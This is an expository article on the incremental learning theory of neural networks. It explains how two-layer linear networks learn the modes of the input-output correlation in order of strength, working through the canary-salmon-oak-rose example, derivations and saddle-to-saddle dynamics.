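# Learning order and covariance strength: the incremental learning theory of neural networks

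## What is learned first, and why do frequency and simplicity compete to explain it?

The incremental learning theory of neural networks describes the order in which a network learns the parts of its task. Theorists developed it for linear networks, which are simple enough to analyze exactly, and traced the order to how strongly each part of the task shows up in the correlation between inputs and outputs in the training data. Two other explanations are widely used. Some researchers expect networks to learn frequent patterns first, and others expect them to learn simple patterns first. The theory would replace both explanations with one measurable quantity.

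### Training, loss and plateaus

A neural network computes outputs from inputs using a large set of adjustable numbers called weights. During training, the loss measures how wrong the outputs are. A common loss is squared error, the squared difference between each output and its correct value, averaged over the training examples. Gradient descent lowers the loss in small steps. Each step moves the weights slightly in the direction opposite to the gradient, which is the direction that raises the loss fastest. When the steps are very small, the weights follow an almost smooth path, and most of the theory concerns an idealised version of that path called gradient flow.

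The loss can stay nearly level for a long stretch of training, called a plateau, and then drop quickly. An average over a whole training set tends to hide this, because many small drops at different moments add up to a smooth curve. In *Smooth Scaling Laws Hide Stepwise Token Learning*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) examined the loss on individual tokens in language models of up to 6 billion parameters. These models predict text one token, a word or piece of a word, at a time. The loss on a single token typically stayed on a high plateau, fell over a short interval and settled on a lower plateau. The researchers fitted an S-shaped curve to each token's loss and took the midpoint of the fall as the token's learning time.

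A network learns one part of a task before another if the main drop in loss on the first part comes earlier. Learning is incremental when these drops come one after another instead of all together.

The order is also fairly stable from one model to the next, so it needs an explanation. *What Do Language Models Learn and When?* (2026) tracked when language models reached fixed accuracy levels on a set of simple tasks. The resulting orders had a correlation of 0.81 across 45 pairs of models, where 1 would mean identical orders.

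### The two explanations

Frequency means how often something occurs in the training data. It should matter because gradient descent follows the average over examples, so a pattern present in one example out of ten affects the weights more often than a pattern present in one out of a thousand. In *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023) formalized this idea by assuming that a network's ability consists of separate skills, called quanta, which training acquires in order of how often prediction requires them. In one version, the number of training steps a skill needs is inversely proportional to its frequency, so a skill half as common takes twice as many.

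They tested the model on an artificial task with 500 subtasks, a few common and most rare. Each subtask asked whether a particular set of three bits, out of a string of 100, contained an odd or an even number of ones. The loss on each subtask stayed on a plateau and then dropped, and the drops came roughly in order of frequency. *Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units* (2026) ran a similar experiment with 64 subtasks of two bits each and found a correlation of −0.80 between frequency and learning time. Two repeat runs from new starting weights gave −0.77 and −0.71. In both experiments all the subtasks were equally complicated, so the results show the effect of frequency when simplicity is constant, but not what happens when the more frequent subtask is also the more complicated one.

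The simplicity explanation starts from the observation, made in many kinds of network, that a network computes a simple function of its input early in training and more complicated functions as training goes on. Papers define "simple" differently. In *Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics Explains A Simplicity Bias Across Neural Network Architectures*, Zhang, Saxe and Latham (2025) call a function simple if a network can express it with few units. A unit is one hidden neuron (a neuron between input and output), one convolutional kernel (a small filter that an image network slides across a picture) or one attention head (a component of language models that picks out the relevant earlier words).

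Two experiments isolate the effect of simplicity, as the bit-counting tasks isolate the effect of frequency. *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (2020) used data in which a simple feature and several complex ones each sufficed to classify every example. Randomising the complex features did not hurt the networks' accuracy, but randomising the simple one reduced it to chance. Frequency cannot explain this result, since every feature was equally available. The experiment bears only indirectly on learning order, however, because it tests what a network relies on after training. Wang and colleagues examined order more directly. They trained a network on arithmetic expressions of ten different lengths, all equally common, and it mastered the shortest first and the longest last.

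Frequency and simplicity each explain learning order well when an experimenter holds the other fixed, but in ordinary text both vary at once. In their language models, Wang and colleagues found earlier learning times for frequent tokens, and also for tokens that the model could predict from only a few preceding words. Either trend could be the source of the other. Jian and Manning (2026), in *Humans and transformer LMs*, ran into the same problem with GPT-2, an early language model from OpenAI. GPT-2 learned which verbs take an object within the first 100 training steps, then broader classes of verb meaning, and only after step 1,000 the structure of relative clauses such as "the person that they sold the land to". This order looks like a progression from simple to complex, but Jian and Manning point out that it could in principle come from how often each construction appears in text, and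 that the two explanations still have to be separated.

The word "frequency" has two meanings here. It can mean how often something occurs, as in the claim that networks learn high-frequency words first. In Fourier analysis, which breaks a function into waves, it means the rate at which a wave oscillates, and a function of low Fourier frequency changes gently as its input changes. *SimBa* (2024), a paper on network design for reinforcement learning, uses "low-frequency patterns" in the Fourier sense when it describes networks that favour smooth functions. This is a claim about simplicity, and it is compatible with the claim about high-frequency words. Below, "frequency" alone always means how often something occurs, and "Fourier frequency" means the rate of oscillation.

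### A rule against an exception

The two explanations conflict in the English past tense. Most verbs follow the rule of adding *-ed*, as in *help, helped*, but a minority are irregular, as in *come, came*. Only 218 of the 4,253 verbs in a training set that *Are we there yet?* (2019) describes are irregular. Irregular verbs make up a much larger share of running text, because the most common verbs are mostly irregular. Cuskley, Pugliese and colleagues (2014), in *Internal and External Dynamics in Language*, counted past-tense forms in American texts from 1830 to 1989 and found that 65 to 70 percent were irregular. New verbs mostly enter the language as regular verbs, with very low frequency.

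Suppose a network learns to produce past tenses from such text, where *came* appears constantly and many regular verbs appear only once or twice. If frequency determines what is learned first, the network should learn *came* early and the past tense of each rare regular verb much later. If simplicity determines it, the network should first learn the one short rule that covers thousands of verbs and, for a time, produce *comed*.

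Evidence from children does not settle whether frequency or simplicity determines what is learned first. *Recurrent Neural Networks in Linguistic Theory* (2018) reviews the usual account, in which children first say *came*, then say *comed* while they acquire the general rule, and finally return to *came*. The same work adds that many irregular verbs go back and forth between the correct and regularised forms, so the usual account simplifies the data.

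Frequency and simplicity are hard to decide between partly because neither explanation is precise enough to be proven wrong. The ending *-ed* is rare if we count each regular verb separately, but common if we add up all the verbs that take it. By the figures of Cuskley and colleagues, it would cover about a third of past-tense forms. The frequency explanation doesn't specify which count matters, and the simplicity explanation doesn't say how many extra occurrences would make up for a more complicated pattern.

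Some recent experiments suggest that there is an exchange rate between frequency and simplicity. *Why Larger Models Learn More* (2026) found that a network can learn a more frequent task after a rarer one if the frequent task is also more complex, and that predicting the order requires both properties. *Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units* measured this tradeoff with pairs of tasks in which the "child" sits one level deeper in a hierarchy than its "parent". The network learned the child first in none of 96 cases when the child was 1.1 times as frequent as the parent, in 7 when it was twice as frequent, and in 73 when it was five times as frequent. These are measurements on artificial tasks, and a theory would have to derive the exchange rate from the data beforehand.

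### Linear networks and their modes

Ordinary networks apply a nonlinear function between layers. A linear network omits this function, so each layer only multiplies its input by a weight matrix. Two layers with weight matrices $W_1$ and $W_2$ turn an input $x$ into $W_2W_1x$, which a single layer with the matrix $W_2W_1$ could also compute. A linear network of any depth can therefore represent only linear maps, in which doubling the input doubles the output and the response to a sum of inputs is the sum of the responses.

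Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2018) emphasise in *A mathematical theory of semantic development in deep neural networks* that depth changes how a linear network trains. The output depends on a product of weights, so the effect of adjusting one layer depends on the other's current weights. The equations that govern the weights are therefore nonlinear, even though the network is linear. Linear networks are useful because their loss shows plateaus and sudden drops, yet theorists can still solve the equations.

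When the loss is squared error and the steps are small, the training of such a network depends on the data only through two matrices of averages. The input-output correlation matrix, $\Sigma_{yx}$, has a row for each output and a column for each input, and each entry is the average of that output times that input over the training data. The input covariance matrix, $\Sigma_x$, contains the average product of each pair of inputs. Despite their names, both matrices use the raw values, without subtracting means or rescaling, so entries can be larger than 1.

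Take a network with two inputs, A and B, and two outputs. Half of the training examples switch on A and ask for the outputs (6, 2). The other half switch on B and ask for (2, 6). Averaging gives

$$\Sigma_{yx}=\begin{pmatrix}3&1\\1&3\end{pmatrix}=4\cdot\frac12\begin{pmatrix}1&1\\1&1\end{pmatrix}+2\cdot\frac12\begin{pmatrix}1&-1\\-1&1\end{pmatrix}.$$

The split on the right is the singular value decomposition (SVD), which works for any matrix. Each term is a mode, which pairs one input direction with one output direction. The number in front of a mode is its singular value, also called the mode strength. The first mode has strength 4 and pairs "A and B alike" with "both outputs alike", so it represents what the two inputs have in common. The second has strength 2 and represents the difference between them.

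Rank is the number of modes with nonzero strength, which is 2 for this matrix. A network that had learned only the first mode would compute a map of rank 1. It would output (4, 4) for both A and B, the average of the two correct outputs. A two-layer linear network with a single hidden neuron can't compute a map of rank above 1, so for linear networks "few units" and "low rank" are the same notion of simplicity.

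Saxe and colleagues give a more concrete case with four items, a canary, a salmon, an oak and a rose, and properties such as *can move* and *has petals*. One mode treats all four items alike. Another separates animals from plants, a third separates the canary from the salmon, and a fourth separates the oak from the rose. The animal-plant mode is stronger than the last two because it accounts for more of the data. The distinctions differ in strength even when all four items appear equally often.

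Frequency affects strength too. If A came up more often than B in the small example, A's column of the matrix would grow. Changing the targets to (5, 3) and (3, 5) while keeping the frequencies the same would also change the strengths, reducing the second mode's strength from 2 to 1. Strength therefore depends on how often examples occur and on how large and widely shared their associations are.

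### The theory

A linear network that starts from small weights learns the modes of $\Sigma_{yx}$ one at a time, strongest first. Between modes, the weights pass close to a saddle point, and the loss plateaus until they move away.

A saddle point is a setting of the weights where the gradient is zero but the loss can still fall in some direction, like the top of a mountain pass, where the ground is level but drops away on either side. Theorists use the term saddle-to-saddle dynamics for training that moves from near one saddle point to near another.

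If this is right, learning order depends on mode strength rather than on frequency or simplicity themselves. Networks would learn frequent things early because repetition tends to raise mode strength. They would also progress from simple to complex, because a network that has learned one mode has a map of lower rank than a network that has learned two. Rank alone doesn't determine which mode comes first, since each mode taken singly has rank 1. For the past tense, one could predict whether *-ed* or *came* is learned first by comparing their mode strengths, which can be calculated from the data before any training.

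The exact argument requires a linear network with a small initialisation, meaning starting weights close to zero. It is simplest when the inputs are uncorrelated and equally strong. Large starting weights can instead lead to the kernel regime, also called lazy training, in which the network behaves like a linear model on the features it had at the start and may not learn in separate stages.

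## Why does a two-layer linear network learn its strongest mode first?

In a two-layer linear network with small starting weights, each mode grows at a speed that depends on its strength and on how much of it the network has already learned. Stronger modes therefore grow faster early in training. Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2013), in *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning*, derived this result from the equations of gradient descent by rewriting the weights so that each mode has its own pair of numbers, then solving the equation for a single pair.

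### How the two weight matrices change

The network's output is $W_2W_1x$, and $W_1x$ is the activity of its hidden neurons. The loss is half the squared error,

$$L=\tfrac12\left\langle \lVert y-W_2W_1x\rVert^2\right\rangle ,$$

where the angle brackets stand for the average over the training examples. In the limit of very small steps, gradient descent changes the weights according to

$$\tau\frac{dW_1}{dt}=W_2^{T}\left(\Sigma_{yx}-W_2W_1\Sigma_x\right),\qquad \tau\frac{dW_2}{dt}=\left(\Sigma_{yx}-W_2W_1\Sigma_x\right)W_1^{T}.$$

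Here $\tau$ is a time constant, which is larger when the learning rate is smaller. The superscript $T$ means that a matrix's rows and columns are swapped. The expression in brackets is the part of the input-output correlation that the network does not yet reproduce. This part shrinks to zero by the end of training if the hidden layer is wide enough.

The equation for each layer also contains the other layer's weights, so neither layer can learn until the other has nonzero weights. In *Learning hierarchical category structure in deep neural networks*, Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2013) call this coupling the crucial element that a hidden layer adds.

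The derivation assumes that $\Sigma_x$ is the identity matrix, so the inputs are uncorrelated and each has an average square of 1. Whitening, a common preprocessing step, gives data this property. The assumption also holds, up to a constant factor, when each item has its own input neuron. Saxe and colleagues concede that it is unlikely to hold exactly in any natural domain, and correlated inputs can change the order of learning. Under this assumption, the expression in brackets becomes $\Sigma_{yx}-W_2W_1$, and $\Sigma_{yx}$ is the only feature of the data that affects training.

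### One equation for each mode

Write $s$ for the strength of a mode. The modes of $\Sigma_{yx}$ suggest a change of coordinates. Instead of tracking the weight from each input neuron to each hidden neuron, track the weights that carry each mode's input direction into the hidden layer. Call this list of weights $a_\alpha$ for mode $\alpha$, and let $b_\alpha$ be the list that carries the hidden layer's activity to the mode's output direction. The dot product $a_\alpha\cdot b_\alpha$ is then the amount of mode $\alpha$ that the network has learned, and the loss becomes

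$$L=\frac12\sum_\alpha\left(s_\alpha-a_\alpha\cdot b_\alpha\right)^2+\frac12\sum_{\alpha\neq\beta}\left(a_\alpha\cdot b_\beta\right)^2+\text{constant}.$$

The first sum falls as the network's version of each mode approaches the correct strength. The second sum measures crosstalk, in which the input direction of one mode activates the output direction of another. Crosstalk can occur because all the modes pass through the same hidden neurons.

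Saxe and colleagues removed the crosstalk by choosing a particular kind of starting point. For each mode, $a_\alpha$ and $b_\alpha$ point in the same direction in the hidden layer, and the directions of different modes are at right angles. The second sum is then zero and stays zero throughout training, so the modes never affect one another. Only the lengths $a$ and $b$ of the two lists matter, and for each mode they obey

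$$\tau\frac{da}{dt}=b\,(s-ab),\qquad \tau\frac{db}{dt}=a\,(s-ab).$$

Small random weights do not satisfy this condition exactly. Saxe and colleagues note in the supplement to their 2018 paper that the solutions still approximate training from such weights well, because crosstalk decays during training.

Let $u=ab$ be the learned strength of the mode. The product rule gives $\tau\,du/dt=(a^2+b^2)(s-u)$. The quantity $a^2-b^2$ never changes during training, since $a^2$ and $b^2$ always grow by the same amount. If both weights start near zero, the difference between their squares stays near zero too, so $a$ and $b$ are nearly equal by the time either is large. Setting $a=b$ replaces $a^2+b^2$ with $2u$ and leaves one equation:

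$$\tau\frac{du}{dt}=2u\,(s-u).$$

Equal lengths are a reasonable approximation for random weights, because two vectors with many small random entries have about the same length. Saxe and colleagues also solved the case of unequal lengths and found that the learning time is still inversely proportional to $s$ when the difference is small.

### Why growth depends on current size

This is the logistic equation. Growth is slow at the beginning because the factor $u$ is small, and this factor appears because the map is a product of two weights. Growth slows near the end because the factor $s-u$ shrinks, which is the part of the mode that the network still has to learn.

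Suppose $a$ and $b$ are both 0.03. Raising $a$ by 0.01 raises the product $ab$ by only 0.0003, because the change is multiplied by $b$. The loss barely changes, so the gradient on $a$ is small, and the gradient on $b$ is small for the same reason. As each weight grows, changes to the other affect the product more, and both gradients increase. If both weights started at exactly zero, neither would change, because that point is a saddle point.

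While $u$ is much smaller than $s$, the equation is approximately $\tau\,du/dt=2su$, so $u$ grows exponentially at rate $2s/\tau$. Two modes that start equally small therefore separate quickly if their strengths differ. By the time a mode of strength 2.65 has grown a hundredfold, a mode of strength 1 has grown less than sixfold.

The full solution, starting from a small value $\epsilon$, is an S-shaped curve:

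$$u(t)=\frac{s\,e^{2st/\tau}}{e^{2st/\tau}-1+s/\epsilon}.$$

The curve stays close to zero, rises steeply and levels off at $s$. Solving for the time at which $u$ comes within $\epsilon$ of $s$ gives

$$t\approx\frac{\tau}{s}\ln\frac{s}{\epsilon}.$$

The logarithm changes slowly, so the learning time is roughly proportional to $1/s$. A mode with twice the strength takes about half as long to learn.

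The same equation shows why a small initialisation produces sharp steps. A mode reaches half its final strength at

$$t_{\text{half}}=\frac{\tau}{2s}\ln\left(\frac{s}{\epsilon}-1\right),$$

while the steep part of the curve lasts only about $2\tau/s$, a length that does not depend on $\epsilon$. Starting a thousand times closer to zero lengthens the wait before a mode rises by about $3.45\,\tau/s$ and leaves the rise itself just as fast. The added wait is longer for weaker modes, so smaller starting weights also spread the modes further apart in time.

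If the hidden layer has fewer neurons than $\Sigma_{yx}$ has modes, the network never learns some of them. Saxe and colleagues point out that a network with $N$ hidden neurons learns only the $N$ strongest modes, which give the closest possible rank-$N$ map. *Compositionality and systematicity emerge from iterated learning in deep linear networks* assumes more hidden neurons than modes because a narrower network would learn only the strongest ones.

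### What happens without a hidden layer

A single-layer network computes $Wx$. Trained on the same data with the same loss, it ends with the same map as the two-layer network. Its modes nevertheless follow a different equation, $\tau\,db/dt=s-b$, where $b$ is now the learned strength of a mode. Starting from zero, the solution is

$$b(t)=s\left(1-e^{-t/\tau}\right).$$

The rate of change has no factor of $b$, because there is no second weight between $W$ and the output. Each mode starts growing at once, at a speed proportional to its strength $s$. It also has a distance $s$ to cover, so its strength doesn't affect how long it takes to learn. Every mode reaches half its final value after $0.69\,\tau$, and at any moment the network has learned the same fraction of each.

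If a mode counts as learned once it is within a fixed distance $\epsilon$ of its final value, the single-layer network takes slightly longer to learn the stronger mode, since the time for a mode of strength $s$ is $\tau\ln(s/\epsilon)$. With $\epsilon=0.001$, it needs $7.88\,\tau$ for a mode of strength 2.65 and $6.91\,\tau$ for a mode of strength 1. The two-layer network needs $2.98\,\tau$ and $6.91\,\tau$ for the same modes. Both networks are trained on the same data, so the strong ordering must come from the hidden layer.

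Jarvis, Klein and colleagues (2024), in *On the Specialization of Neural Modules*, tested this contrast on a different task with eight training examples. They trained a single-layer network and one with a hidden layer, and computed the singular values of the learned map after every pass through the data. The measured curves closely followed the predicted ones for both networks, but only the network with a hidden layer showed distinct stages. Their equations also allow inputs with unequal variances, in which case the single-layer network's learning speeds depend on those variances.

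### Four items and seven properties

The canary, salmon, oak and rose show how the formula works on data. Give them seven properties. All four items grow, the two animals move, the two plants have roots, and each item has one property of its own: the canary flies, the salmon swims, the oak has bark and the rose has petals. Each item has its own input neuron, and the target is 1 for a property the item has and 0 otherwise. The entries of $\Sigma_{yx}$ are then:

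| Property | Canary | Salmon | Oak | Rose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grows | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Moves | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Has roots | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Flies | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Swims | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Has bark | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Has petals | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

This matrix sums over the four examples, as the 2013 derivation does. Averaging would divide both $\Sigma_{yx}$ and $\Sigma_x$ by four, which would only slow training by a factor of four.

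We can find the strength of each mode by counting the properties that items share. Each item has three properties, and it shares two with the other member of its category and one with each item outside the category. For the mode that treats all four items alike, the squared strength is $3+2+1+1=7$. For the mode that separates animals from plants, the items outside the category count negatively, so the squared strength is $3+2-1-1=3$. The mode that separates the canary from the salmon has squared strength $3-2=1$, as does the mode that separates the oak from the rose.

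| Mode | Strength | Half-learning time from a start of 0.001 | Contribution to "salmon can fly" |
|---|---|---|---|
| All four items alike | 2.65 | 1.49 τ | +0.25 |
| Animals against plants | 1.73 | 2.15 τ | +0.25 |
| Canary against salmon | 1 | 3.45 τ | −0.5 |
| Oak against rose | 1 | 3.45 τ | 0 |

The general mode is 2.65 times as strong as the canary-salmon mode, but the canary-salmon mode takes only 2.32 times as long to reach half its final strength. The two ratios differ because of the logarithm in the learning time, which is larger for a stronger mode because it has a higher final value to reach.

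When the network has learned only the general mode, its output for every item is the average of all four: 1 for growing, 0.5 each for moving and having roots, and 0.25 for each of the other properties. After it learns the animal-plant mode, its output for both animals is the average of the canary and the salmon: 1 for growing and moving, 0 for having roots, and 0.5 each for flying and swimming. The canary and salmon get different outputs only after the network learns the canary-salmon mode.

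The network's prediction for whether a salmon can fly therefore starts near 0, climbs to 0.25, then to 0.5, and finally returns to 0. Its error on this fact grows for much of training, even though its total error never rises. The squared error summed over all 28 item-property pairs falls from 12 to 5 to 2 to 0 as the network learns each mode. Learning what animals have in common reduces the error on other pairs by more than it increases the error on whether salmon can fly.

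Saxe and colleagues call such temporary mistakes illusory correlations and compare them to false beliefs that children hold without having seen evidence for them, such as that worms have bones. Similar errors arise whenever some modes raise a prediction and others lower it. In a single-layer network, every prediction moves steadily towards its correct value. If the weights start at zero, the network's prediction that a salmon can fly would stay at 0, because all the modes grow in proportion and their contributions always cancel.

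The values 0.25 and 0.5 describe the limit of extremely small starting weights. With a starting value of 0.001, the modes overlap, and the formula gives a peak prediction of about 0.38 near $2.6\,\tau$. With a starting value of 0.000001, the peak is about 0.48.

Overlap also depends on how far apart the strengths are. For two modes whose strengths differ by a small amount $\Delta$, Saxe and colleagues estimate that the illusion lasts for about $\tau\Delta\ln(s/\epsilon)/s^2$. Suppose each of the four items had nine properties of its own instead of one. The strengths would be 3.87, 3.32, 3 and 3, and from a start of 0.001 the modes would reach half strength at $1.07\tau$, $1.22\tau$, $1.33\tau$ and $1.33\tau$. The order would be the same, but the steps would merge into a nearly smooth curve. Strictly incremental learning therefore needs both small starting weights and well-separated strengths.

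The example does not settle the dispute between frequency and simplicity. The items are equally frequent, but more of them have broader properties, such as growing. Someone who counted properties instead of items could therefore also expect the network to learn that things grow before it learns that canaries fly.

### How categories form in the hidden layer

The same stages appear in the hidden layer. Along each mode, an item's hidden activity is proportional to its position on that mode times the square root of the mode's learned strength. Before the network learns the animal-plant mode, all four items produce nearly the same hidden activity. The activity then comes to differ between animals and plants, and later between individual items. Saxe and colleagues call this progressive differentiation and relate it to evidence that children draw broad distinctions, such as animal against plant,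 before fine ones.

The order in which the network learns its modes also affects how it generalises a new fact. Suppose the network is taught that canaries have some new property, and only the weights from the hidden layer to that property are adjusted. The network will extend the property to other items according to how closely their hidden activity matches the canary's. By the formula of Saxe and colleagues, when the network has learned only the general mode, it gives the new property to all four items at full strength, a value of 1. After it learns the animal-plant mode, the salmon's value is still 1, but each plant's falls to about 0.21. After it learns the canary-salmon mode, the salmon's value is about 0.37 and each plant's is about 0.14. Similarly, studies of children find that older children extend a new property to fewer and more closely related things.

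### Simulations from random weights

The exact solution assumes a special starting point, so Saxe and colleagues checked it against networks with ordinary small random weights. Their training set had 32 uncorrelated inputs, each paired with 1,000 features. They generated the features from a five-level binary tree with the 32 items at its tips. Each feature started at the root as either +1 or −1, and its sign flipped with probability 0.1 along each branch, so items with a recent common ancestor tended to share features. The network had 32 hidden neurons, and the theoretical curves used a starting strength of 0.000001.

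They trained a linear network on this task, and also a nonlinear network whose hidden layer applies tanh, an S-shaped function that flattens large values. A nonlinear network has no single matrix whose modes they could measure directly, so they computed the correlation between its inputs and its own outputs during training and measured how much of each mode of the data it contained. The predicted curves approximated both networks reasonably well.

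The simulated networks did not match the formula exactly. Saxe and colleagues measured the difference between the actual and predicted half-learning times as a fraction of the predicted time, and repeated the simulation from 100 random starting points. They attributed the delays to competition between modes and, in the nonlinear network, to the flattening of tanh, which weakens the signal once activity is large. Random weights contain some crosstalk between modes, which the exact solution leaves out.

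In a cleaner test in the companion paper, Saxe and colleagues used a three-level tree with four items and 10,000 features, which produces only three distinct strengths. Ten linear networks with different random weights closely followed the predicted curves.

The agreement with the tanh network is weaker evidence than it may look, because tanh is almost a straight line near zero, so a tanh network with small weights starts out behaving like a linear one. The inputs were also uncorrelated, as the theory requires. Saxe and colleagues warned that the similarity was probably "problem dependent" and that their solutions should not be expected to stay accurate once a network leaves its nearly linear regime.

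### Broad distinctions before fine ones

The order in the four-item example, from general to specific, could be an accident of the properties chosen for it. Saxe and colleagues showed in 2018 that the same order follows for a whole class of hierarchical data. They used the kind of branching tree from the simulations and calculated the strengths directly. Let $P$ be the number of items, $N$ the number of features and $M_k$ the number of branching points at level $k$ of the tree, with level 0 at the root. Let $q_k$ be the average agreement between two items whose most recent common ancestor is at level $k$, where 1 means identical features and 0 means no relation. For a large number of features, the strength of a distinction at level $l$ satisfies

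$$s_l^2=NP\sum_{k=l}^{D-1}\frac{q_k-q_{k-1}}{M_k},$$

where $D$ is the number of levels and $q_{-1}$ is zero. Agreement rises as the common ancestor becomes more recent, so every term in the sum is positive. The sum for a broad distinction includes every term in the sum for a finer one, plus at least one more. Broad distinctions must therefore have greater strengths, and a two-layer linear network will learn them first.

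The companion paper's simulation used a three-level tree with a flip probability of 0.1. The agreement was 0.41 between items in different halves of the tree and 0.64 between items on the same branch. The formula then gives strengths of about 157 for what all four items share, 91 for the division into two halves and 60 for the differences between neighbouring items. All branches appear equally often, so the strengths differ only because of how widely the items share their features.

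Saxe and colleagues find that when each branching point in the tree has many branches, the time to learn a given level grows roughly with the square root of the number of branching points at that level. If every point has the same number of branches, this time grows exponentially with depth. The network would learn coarse distinctions early, and each finer level would take several times as long as the one above it.

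This result depends on the form of the hierarchy, and human learning does not always go from broad to fine. People learn the names of middle-level categories such as *bird* faster than broader names such as *animal* or narrower ones such as *robin*. Saxe and colleagues suggest that this need not conflict with broad-to-fine learning, because infants learn broad distinctions before the age at which researchers usually test naming. They also found hierarchies in which the theory predicts that middle-level distinctions are learned first. If the features of different middle-level categories tend to be opposites, the agreement between them is negative, which weakens the broad distinctions and strengthens the middle-level ones.

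## Why does learning pause and jump between saddle points?

The equation for a single mode assumes initial weights that keep the modes from interacting. Ordinary random weights give every hidden neuron a mixture of all the modes, but such networks still tend to learn the modes one at a time because of the shape of the loss. At each saddle point that training passes, the network computes the best map that a narrower network could compute.

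### The saddle at zero

Hidden neuron $i$ has a list of incoming weights, $w_i^{\text{in}}$, and a list of outgoing weights, $w_i^{\text{out}}$. The network's map $W$ is the sum of $w_i^{\text{out}}(w_i^{\text{in}})^T$ over all hidden neurons. Write $E=\Sigma_{yx}-W\Sigma_x$ for the correlation that the network still has to learn. For a single neuron, the earlier equations for the weight matrices become

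$$\tau\frac{dw_i^{\text{out}}}{dt}=E\,w_i^{\text{in}},\qquad \tau\frac{dw_i^{\text{in}}}{dt}=E^{T}w_i^{\text{out}}.$$

Zero weights are a saddle point, as they were for a single mode. If one neuron has weights of size $c$ along the input and output directions of the strongest mode, the loss is about $s_1c^2$ lower than at zero, where $s_1$ is that mode's strength.

In the earlier example with two inputs, A and B, the modes have strengths 4 and 2, and the loss at zero weights is 20. A neuron with $c=0.01$ lowers the loss by only 0.0004, so the loss starts on a plateau.

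### The saddle after the first mode

When that network has learned only its first mode, it outputs (4, 4) for both A and B, and the loss is 4. The correlation that it does not yet reproduce is

$$E=\begin{pmatrix}1&-1\\-1&1\end{pmatrix},$$

which is the second mode with its strength of 2. Every hidden neuron now responds equally to A and B and raises both outputs equally. Changing a neuron's outgoing weights can't reduce the error, because the neuron still gives A and B the same output. Changing only its incoming weights can't help either, because the two outputs still rise and fall together. Both gradients are zero, although the loss is not.

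A second neuron can lower the loss if it responds to the difference between A and B and pushes the two outputs in opposite directions. The reduction is only about $2c^2$ when its weights have size $c$, so the loss plateaus again while the weights grow. A network with one hidden neuron can't do better than (4, 4), so the same map is a minimum for that network and a saddle point for the wider one.

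### Narrow networks inside wide ones

Zhang and colleagues prove a general version of this result. A fixed point is a setting of the weights where the gradient is zero. For every fixed point of a network, any wider network with the same architecture has a fixed point where it computes the same map.

The simplest way to build the wider network is to add a neuron whose weights are all zero. Another is to copy an existing neuron's incoming weights and divide its outgoing weights between the original and the copy. In a linear network, the new neuron can also be a mixture of several existing ones. In each case, the gradients in the wider network are equal or proportional to those in the narrower one, so they are also zero.

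The best solution of a network that is too narrow for its task is therefore also a fixed point of every wider network. In linear networks it is always a saddle point, so the loss can still fall in some direction.

Sets of weights called invariant manifolds connect these saddle points. Training that starts on an invariant manifold never leaves it. If two neurons have identical weights, for example, they receive identical gradients and stay identical. In a linear network, a neuron whose weights are a particular mixture of the other neurons' weights remains that mixture throughout training. A network with one neuron fewer could then compute the same map, and Zhang and colleagues call the number of neurons needed to compute it the network's effective width.

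If all the hidden neurons had proportional weights, the effective width would be one, and training would move the network to the best rank-one map and leave it there. Random weights are never exactly proportional, so in practice the network only approaches that map. The small remaining differences between neurons then grow along the second mode, and the network moves towards the best rank-two map. Each later stage repeats this process with an effective width one larger.

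Unlike the single-mode formula, this account predicts that the starting weights need to be close to an invariant manifold, but not to a saddle point, for learning to pause and jump. Zhang and colleagues tested this by starting linear networks from large, low-rank weights with a small random perturbation. The loss dropped immediately, then showed plateaus and sudden falls.

The account also explains why linear networks with a single output have only one plateau. One hidden neuron can represent any linear map from the inputs to one output, so there is no saddle point after the one at zero.

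### How fast the other modes fall behind

Random starting weights are close to zero but contain every mode in similar amounts. The network approaches the rank-one saddle only if the strongest mode grows sufficiently larger than the others. While the weights are small, $W$ is the product of two small matrices, so $E$ nearly equals $\Sigma_{yx}$. In every hidden neuron, the component of the weights along mode $k$ then grows as $e^{s_kt/\tau}$.

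Let $\epsilon$ be the typical size of a single starting weight. In the previous section $\epsilon$ stood for the starting strength of a mode, which is a product of two weights. The component along the strongest mode reaches a size of about 1 at time

$$T=\frac{\tau}{s_1}\ln\frac1\epsilon.$$

By then, the component along the next mode has grown from $\epsilon$ to

$$\epsilon\,e^{s_2T/\tau}=\epsilon^{\,1-s_2/s_1}.$$

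Zhang and colleagues prove this for the approximate equations with independent Gaussian starting weights. The result gives an order of magnitude that depends only on the starting size and the ratio of the two strengths.

| Ratio $s_2/s_1$ | Second component when $\epsilon=0.001$ | Second component when $\epsilon=0.000001$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.03 | 0.001 |
| 0.65 | 0.09 | 0.008 |
| 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.25 |

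With a ratio of 0.5 and $\epsilon=0.001$, the network is close to rank one when the first mode appears, and the stages are distinct. With a ratio of 0.9, the second component is already half the size of the first at that point, so the stages blur together. Reducing that fraction to 0.03 would require starting weights of about $10^{-15}$. The general and animal-plant modes in the canary example have a ratio of 0.65, an intermediate case.

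The same calculation gives the length of the second plateau. The second component must still grow from $\epsilon^{1-s_2/s_1}$ to about 1 at rate $s_2/\tau$, which takes

$$\tau\left(\frac1{s_2}-\frac1{s_1}\right)\ln\frac1\epsilon.$$

If the two strengths are equal, this time is zero and the network learns both modes together. Zhang and colleagues confirmed this in simulations with three modes. The plateaus shortened as the strengths became more similar, and only the initial plateau remained when they were equal.

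They also trained two-layer linear networks to distinguish pairs of handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset, starting from weights of about $10^{-6}$. The strengths that control the first and second plateaus are 4.20 and 3.90 for the digits 0 and 1, and 4.62 and 1.38 for 3 and 5, which look more alike. The second plateau was longer for the similar digits, and the plateau lengths were approximately consistent with these strengths. Each sudden fall in the loss coincided with the growth of one singular value of the first-layer weights.

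In a linear network, all neurons align with the same mode at the same time, so adding neurons barely changes the loss curve, provided the network has enough of them to learn every mode. In simplified attention models, however, some units learn faster than others, and adding units shortens the plateaus.

The theorem describes the escape from zero. For the later stages, Zhang and colleagues give an approximate argument that the same growth process repeats on the remaining correlation, but this does not establish which saddle comes next. A linear network with four distinct modes has four saddle maps of rank one, six of rank two and four of rank three, since a fixed point can contain any subset of the modes. It is an open problem which of these the network visits when nothing is assumed about the data.

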